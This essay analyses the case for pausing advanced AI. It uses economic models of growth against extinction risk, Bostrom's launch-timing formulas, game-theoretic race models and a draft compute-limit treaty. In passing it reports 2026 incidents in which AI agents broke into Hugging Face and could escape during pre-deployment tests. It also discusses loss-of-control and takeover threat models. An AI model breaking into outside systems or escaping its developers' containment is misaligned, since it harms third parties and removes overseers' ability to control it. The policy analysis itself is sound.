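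In the ChatGPT research, 98% of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that 250 people imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI and guessed how much sooner AI would bring it. Amodei's cures and Bostrom's reversal of ageing are also forecasts. The economic evidence is even weaker, because hours saved by individual scientists do not show that the economy will grow by 10% a year, and the 2026 productivity data showed nothing close to that growth.

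### Growth against extinction

How much danger would be worth accepting if the forecasts came true? The economist Charles Jones worked through the question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, people choose how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at rate g but carries a chance δ of ending the world. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to

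c = c₀e^(gT)

and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). People should choose the T that gives the highest expected welfare, which is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, with death counting as zero. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death. The key parameter, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth can't lift welfare above ū.

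People should keep running the AI until consumption reaches the level c* at which

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Another year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption but carries a chance δ of losing life, valued at v. The gain outweighs the risk while δ × v is smaller than g. Since v rises as people get richer, δ × v eventually exceeds g.

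Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, which he calls extraordinarily rapid, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The AI should then run until v climbs from 6 to 10:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (e⁴ ≈ 55). When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption as 1, so it reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Humanity should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only one in 25 if γ is 2. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, and people should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values γ takes.

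In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction that they should accept in return for different benefits:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

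The 7.1% for infinite consumption, which may look far too low, follows from simple arithmetic. When γ is 2, life today is worth 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, jumping to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls to one in fourteen, or about 7.1%.

Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, changes the acceptable risk of extinction far more than infinite wealth does. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does, and Jones notes that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The effect is stronger when Jones lowers the discount rate, giving the future more weight. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption then drops from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen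 life, but rises to 91% if it does, because every later generation would also live longer.

Economists mostly work with values of γ above 1, so Jones's model gives little support for gambling on AI for wealth alone. The case for a large gamble depends on AI helping people live longer, and the evidence for that was the weakest as of 2026. Jones says that his yearly risks are "completely made up", and his model doesn't let the planner wait for safety research to make the AI less dangerous. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

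### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper begins with longer life, the benefit that most favours AI in Jones's model. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who will certainly die without surgery.

His first calculation is very simple. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that they died only at the rate 20-year-olds do now, they would live about 1,400 years more. Launching it immediately therefore raises average life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

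(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, close to Jones's figures for a halved death rate. The enormous number comes entirely from the 1,400 years. And because the formula concerns only the average, it would also approve of killing 96% of people for certain to give the other 4% that lifespan.

Bostrom treats this as a starting point and goes on to ask when to launch. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The best delay is

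t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, waiting isn't worthwhile. Some of his answers are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
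| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The delay in the middle row is eight months because the gain and loss from waiting are nearly equal. A year of research would cut a 20% risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is also two points.

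That 2.5% makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom chose a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, only about 0.75% of the world's population. With 0.75% in his formula, the recommended delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people alive today would die faster as they aged, but it suggests a delay of years. When the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year, the formula still favours launching now. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day, a year's delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

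In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future or being more averse to risk usually lengthens the best delay before launching advanced AI, while the hope of a much better life shortens it. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would also shorten the delay.

In his more elaborate models, he assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build superintelligence quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this plan because they began during companies' own tests, and a pause before deployment doesn't protect people if the system can escape during it.

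### Why he once put safety first

The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. An *impersonal* view also counts people who might come to exist. Bostrom's earlier work shows how much the choice between these views matters.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of our local supercluster. Even on conservative assumptions, each second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, whereas extinction would lose them all. On this reasoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1% of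 a billion years is 10 million.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) models a less extreme version of this reasoning, weighing the risk of launching advanced AI against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. In the model, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work raises its chance of survival by more than a year of those other risks lowers it. If the other risks total 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until AI risk is just under 1%. If the other risks total 0.5% a year, it should wait about 14 years and accept an AI risk of 4.5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational. So even protecting humanity from war and pandemics can justify taking some risk with AI, though much less than Bostrom's first calculation allows.

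Bostrom's 2003 paper already said that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, so his newer argument is not simply a change of mind. In the 2026 online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that the new calculation assumed away most moral problems. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might deserve some influence within a more complex view. Other considerations could easily override it. If someone gives possible future people even a little weight and believes there could be trillions of them, those people's interests will far outweigh the 62 million deaths a year.

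### Delay, narrow tools and consent

The "essential" argument is strongest against people who want to abandon advanced AI forever, and few proposals for restraint go that far. Amodei firmly believes in the benefits, yet he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time for alignment. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have been pointless because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. Jones also acknowledges that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer lower the risk. An advocate of speed therefore has to show that a particular delay would do more harm than good, which means weighing the people who die each day against the reduction in risk.

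Another reply is that humanity can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, including AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. People who worry about AI seizing power are not worried about AlphaFold. But the same research found that specialized and general models complement each other. Scientists use specialized models for predictions and data in their own fields, and general ones for coding, analysis and writing. Giving up general models entirely would therefore make the specialized ones less useful. But most proposed limits would leave today's general models in place and stop only more powerful ones.

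Bostrom's analysis partly supports this reply. He accepts that waiting would do much less harm if medicine made great progress without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now. He considers such a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. He also expects that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates only slowly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. Those trials could also slow a superintelligence's cures, but he assumes in his model that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched.

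The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that builds superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people, most of whom it has never asked. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström will live to 65. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. A dying woman of 80 might rationally want superintelligence today while her healthy grandson would rather wait 20 years, though she might also want to wait for his sake.

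Consent doesn't automatically favour restraint, though, because people who will die during a pause haven't agreed to it either, and no AI policy could win the agreement of everyone it affects. The objection does rule out leaving the choice to the few people who run AI companies. Binder's model suggests that they may be especially poor judges, because selfish actors who want to live should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use the technology and wants more time for public deliberation. The need for deliberation is a reason for some delay even if the public eventually decides to go ahead.

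## Does competition between companies and states defeat any attempt to hold back?

Even if all companies and countries agree that a delay would be worthwhile, each may be unwilling to slow down first because its rivals could overtake it. So they all carry on, although each would have preferred that everyone stop.

### The fear of coming second

The rival in these arguments is nearly always China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes a well-known version from 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected that once the American and Chinese governments took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also see that a few months' delay could leave either one behind for good. He thought any treaty would then be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would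 fear that the other was about to.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used the same argument against the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It pointed out that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues quote the institute's conclusion that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

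Amodei's version of this argument concerns repression as well as national advantage. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that if companies in democracies stopped developing powerful AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that the technology could help their governments watch and repress people far more thoroughly than any past tyranny. If nobody could ever overthrow such a government, that too would be an existential catastrophe. People who worry about existential risk therefore have to compare this danger with the risk of losing control of AI, and ask whether racing raises both.

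Anthropic made a similar point about companies in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It said the world should have the option to slow or pause development, but warned that a unilateral or badly coordinated slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers pressed on.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether an agreement can last depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other was complying. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these payoffs to represent the view of people who favour racing. Each cell shows country A's payoff, then country B's, and higher numbers are better.

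| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. An unenforced promise to pause achieves nothing, because each side would gain by breaking it even if the other side kept its promise.

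Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a race to superintelligence looks more like this:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A still does better to race if B races, but if B pauses, A does better to pause too, getting 10 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma* or a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, since both sides may pause or both may race. An agreement to pause can last without punishment as long as each side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

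If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer that a treaty could hold even if inspections were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs behind the 11% to illustrate the game, and if the payoffs were less lopsided, A would need to trust B much more.

The danger itself can turn one game into the other. In the essay's model, nothing changes if both sides pause. If only one side races, it wins something worth V, unless it loses control of its AI, which has probability q and does harm D. Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − q)V − qD, which is negative when

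q > V/(V + D)

The race is a stag hunt if q, the probability of losing control, is high enough. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, q only has to exceed 10%, a risk that Amodei and Musk have both publicly accepted as realistic.

The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race to a rival because it compares only what a side gets from pausing or racing while its rival pauses, and that side doesn't lose the race in either case. But this harm does raise how much each side must trust the other to pause. V might also be enormous for some people. A reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to stop ageing may see victory as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely.

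### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which the teams can't make agreements with each other. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

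Suppose that capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so it varies twice as much as safety. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and in these examples, so does adding teams. The risk also depends on the technology. If capability varied only between 0 and 1, cutting corners would have more effect on who wins, and even two teams that knew nothing about either team's capability would face a 50% chance of disaster at enmity 1.

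The harm done by information is more surprising. When two teams don't know who is ahead, each sees an even chance of winning, and in this example the extra chance gained by cutting safety isn't worth the extra risk. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows that even a little caution could lose it the race, so it cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to catch up. A leader with a comfortable margin can be careful, but close races are common enough that information raises the average risk.

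AI companies publish test scores with their new models, so they are closer to the right-hand column than the left. That is a poor argument for secrecy, because teams in the model can use information only to compete, whereas real companies and states would also need it to trust one another's promises. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make an agreement harder to reach.

### When would a superpower choose to pause?

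Roussel and colleagues adapted this model in May 2026 to two states that each decide whether to pause or race to superintelligence. They argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. Their model has four main quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is one state's lead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
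- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. It can be greater than 1, the value of a safe victory.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. One that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. In return it gains 0.15 on its rival. With a lead of d, including any such gain, a state wins with probability

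1/(1 + e^(−d/σ))

Its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's.

If two states are equally capable, with σ at 0.1 and C at 1.2, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When W is 1, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.2), or about 0.55, compared with 0.50 if both pause. When W is 0.7, losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, which raises the payoff from racing alone to 0.60 and the payoff from pausing together to 0.65.

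| One state's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff when W = 1 | Payoff when W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Race | Pause | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Race | Race | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Pause | Race | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. Making victory a little less valuable changed the game, even though the danger stayed the same. But in the second case, a state should pause only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will too, compared with 11% under Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

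Depending on the four quantities, the model has one of four outcomes:

- Safe Harmony: both states pause, because each would do so whatever the other did.
- Preemption: both race, as in the first case above.
- Trust: both pausing and both racing are stable, as in the second case.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

A cautious leader has most reason to fear subversion. Suppose that W is 1, C is 2 and one state leads by 0.2. The leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and it does best to pause even if its rival races. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and a state that would otherwise probably lose will find that worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. A large lead can therefore make pausing safer for the leader but less attractive to the state it most needs to persuade.

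For two equal states, the cost of losing control has to pass these levels before they will pause:

| | Pausing together is stable when C is above | Pausing alone is best when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Greater uncertainty helps because cutting corners then improves the odds by less. The assumed risk also matters. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9.

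When W is 1, a government that considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction has a C of 0, so two equal states that both hold this view will race. A C of 1.6 means that falling from domination to catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as falling from victory to domination. Many ordinary citizens would probably put C far higher, but it is less clear whether their leaders would.

The model has only two states, which choose once between racing and pausing and can't choose a slower pace. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a pause harder to sustain. They also treat each state as a single rational actor, whereas a president facing an election may have good reason to ignore a danger ten years away. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July 2026,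 so a government that agreed to a pause might be harmed at home long before it gained anything abroad.

A more basic problem is that the formulas still have one state winning, with a payoff of 1, when both pause. This describes two states building superintelligence with perfect care better than it describes a moratorium, under which neither would build it. If the pausing state built nothing, a lone racer would be certain to finish first, and with C at 1.2 its payoff would be 0.67. With W at 1, an agreement would then be stable only if both states valued the existing balance of power at more than 0.67, on a scale where 0 is being dominated and 1 is winning. A state that mainly wants to be left alone might well value it that highly, but one that wants to rule the world or is already losing ground might not.

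Leaders can act only on the harm they perceive, because nobody knows the true harm. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are shifting in favour of a pause. They cite the open letters, polls of Americans, the safety institutes that several governments founded, and the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the evidence is lopsided, since polls of Americans are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks. In a stag hunt, a pause requires both sides to be worried and each to know that the other is.

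### Would victory be decisive?

The argument for racing depends on W being high. Advocates usually assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that, if true, it makes racing a terrible idea.

Superintelligence could be decisive only if it neutralized other countries' nuclear weapons too suddenly for them to catch up. A nuclear power that saw this coming would regard it as a threat to its existence. It might attack the racing state's data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the usual reason for racing. It could also avoid the danger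 by keeping the project secret, but that is unlikely to work for such an enormous project. Finally, its rivals might not attack if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the racing state's victory would be far from assured. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman add that developers would be most likely to lose control during a sudden leap in capability. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which weakens the case for racing to protect it.

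This is a good reply to people who claim that superintelligence is both decisive and safe to race for. But it doesn't prove that states will cooperate, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. To change this, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%.

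Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead doubt that victory would be decisive. A very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose systems were a step behind. A state would need a long lead to dominate, and long leads are hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model's trained parameters, and experts generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most capable states. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Military power still depends partly on building weapons in large numbers, which better software may not speed up quickly.

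The obvious counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement rapidly increases capabilities, could turn a lead of weeks into a vast one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster and less cautious development also makes it more likely that no human ends up in control, in which case no state would have won anything.

They overstate how much their revised payoffs support pausing. They cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because victory may not be decisive, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival pauses, racing and pausing now both yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and pausing yields 0. A state with the slightest doubt about its rival should therefore still race. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and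 a small change would make their conclusion hold. If racing alone yielded 2.5, a state should pause when it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would.

Their stronger argument is that a state's choice affects its rival's. A state that prepares to race signals to the other side that it must race too, while a state that holds back leaves room for diplomacy and deterrence. The payoff tables can't show this effect, because the rival's behaviour is fixed in them.

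States may also act because they fear a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if that advantage turns out to be impossible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive war by making credible promises not to use powerful AI to destroy other states. They see two obstacles. Breaking such a promise would have serious consequences for a country today, but might have trivial ones if that country dominated the world. A government with peaceful intentions may also change its mind or lose office before then. But rivals don't need complete trust if the alternative is a war between nuclear powers, and modest reassurance is enough for those who doubt that domination is possible or that the United States wants it.

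### What China has, and what it says it wants

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, some months behind the strongest American models. Axios reported in July that the Chinese models were catching up. With a gap that short, a long American pause could plausibly let China take the lead. A decisive American win at the present pace is also implausible, because China would have a similar system before the American advantage had changed much in the world.

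Recursive self-improvement would change this calculation. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), expects that fully automated AI research would produce the kind of advance that previously took three to six months at least once every 24 hours. A country that started 90 days behind could then be some 90 such advances behind. Hammond endorsed the idea that companies should be able to slow down together because he thinks nobody is ready for that kind of progress. But the same forecast also gives a government that trusts its own engineers a strong reason to race.

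The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence is weaker than American rhetoric suggests. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the idea that it was in such a race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has since mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. The Chinese government's aims may be quite different from those of Alibaba's head, just as the American government doesn't adopt every ambition of OpenAI.

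None of this shows what China would do if American companies stopped. It might welcome the chance to slow down, or it might quietly take the lead. People who argue that restraint is futile usually assume the second. The United States has given Chinese planners plenty of reason to expect a race. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the White House's AI plan the following year had "Winning the Race" in its title. The choice would depend as much on how well either country could check the other's compliance, or hold it back by restricting chip exports, as on their stated aims.

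### Companies, and the case for stopping alone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma.

Competition between companies is only partly like competition between states. A company that loses to a competitor may lose its profits and influence, but its owners and staff don't fall under foreign rule, so the winner's advantage should be smaller. If W were only 0.2 in the model by Roussel and colleagues, either of two equal companies would do best to pause alone once C exceeded about 1, instead of 8.9. Companies in one country also share a government that can bind them all. But more than two companies are competing, which usually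 leads competitors to take more risks, and antitrust law limits what they can agree among themselves.

The events of 2026 suggest that companies face real competitive pressure but can sometimes resist it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development without waiting for its competitors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that a burst of progress was fuelling an argument inside OpenAI about how fast it could safely go. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A partial pause after an embarrassing security breach is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the frontier, but it contradicts the claim that no company can stop before its competitors.

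Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, made a hesitant case for stopping alone in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. He said that the right time to slow down was now or in the past, but that it would be hard for one company to do it alone. He thought that fewer than ten people in the world, mostly company heads and national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they agreed, and that one laboratory taking a stand might bring the rest much closer to agreeing.

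Later that summer Irving went further. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory, and that "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". Irving's reasons were that the situation was already very dangerous and that each person or laboratory that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. He added that the conclusion depends on how great the danger is.

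The first reason matches the right-hand column of the thresholds above. If catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough, a company should stop even if its rivals carry on, because taking part makes its own survival less likely. This requires no trust, but it does require a very pessimistic view of the danger or a modest view of the prize. It also assumes that the company can't make the eventual winner safer by staying in the race, though many safety-minded developers believe they are doing so.

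The second reason can apply at lower levels of danger. In a stag hunt among a handful of players, one that visibly gives something up by stopping shows the others that they can trust it. Stopping could still fail if even one capable rival prefers racing. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure of his disagreement than two weeks earlier. The companies have mostly moved away from stopping alone, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause. Irving allowed that the company heads' insistence on moving only together had some merit, but he also called it a very convenient argument.

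## Could limits on AI be enforced and checked?

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop developing advanced AI, they would still have to make everyone else stop, and each would want to know that the other had. Many people think this is hopeless, about like enforcing a law against copying music, because AI is software and know-how. Researchers publish their methods, engineers take what they know to their next employer, and a finished model is only a file. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

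That is largely right about existing models but much less convincing about models nobody has trained yet, because training one takes an enormous amount of unusual hardware.

### Chips as the handle

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Very few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Only one company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China's own supply chain is still young.

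Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of land and power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those below 100.

A limit on training compute gives inspectors something measurable to check. If they know how many chips a developer has, how fast the chips run and for how long, they can calculate the most compute the developer could have used.

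Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous an AI system is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still uses compute thresholds because the science of AI safety is too immature for a treaty to depend on proof that a system is safe. Inspectors could therefore confirm that every developer had obeyed the limit without knowing whether the limit was low enough.

### A draft treaty

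Scher and colleagues work with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November 2025 they published the full text of a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs advance approval and uses only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
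| Above 10²³, if it further trains a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. California's vetoed bill had a threshold 100 times as high as the treaty's ban. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models but could not build larger successors, though a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

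Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the proposal's other limits. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

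Inspectors would then watch the declared chips continuously. They could use cameras and power meters, or rerun some of the declared work to check whether it matched. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

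The treaty also restricts research, which many scientists will consider its worst feature. The restrictions cover work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. Members would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing research that the technical body prohibited. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies currently employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But many more people could learn to do this work over several decades, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions have learned the basics.

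Violators of the treaty would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. The treaty would also allow such attacks on countries that hadn't signed it, including nuclear-armed ones, which would have made no such promise.

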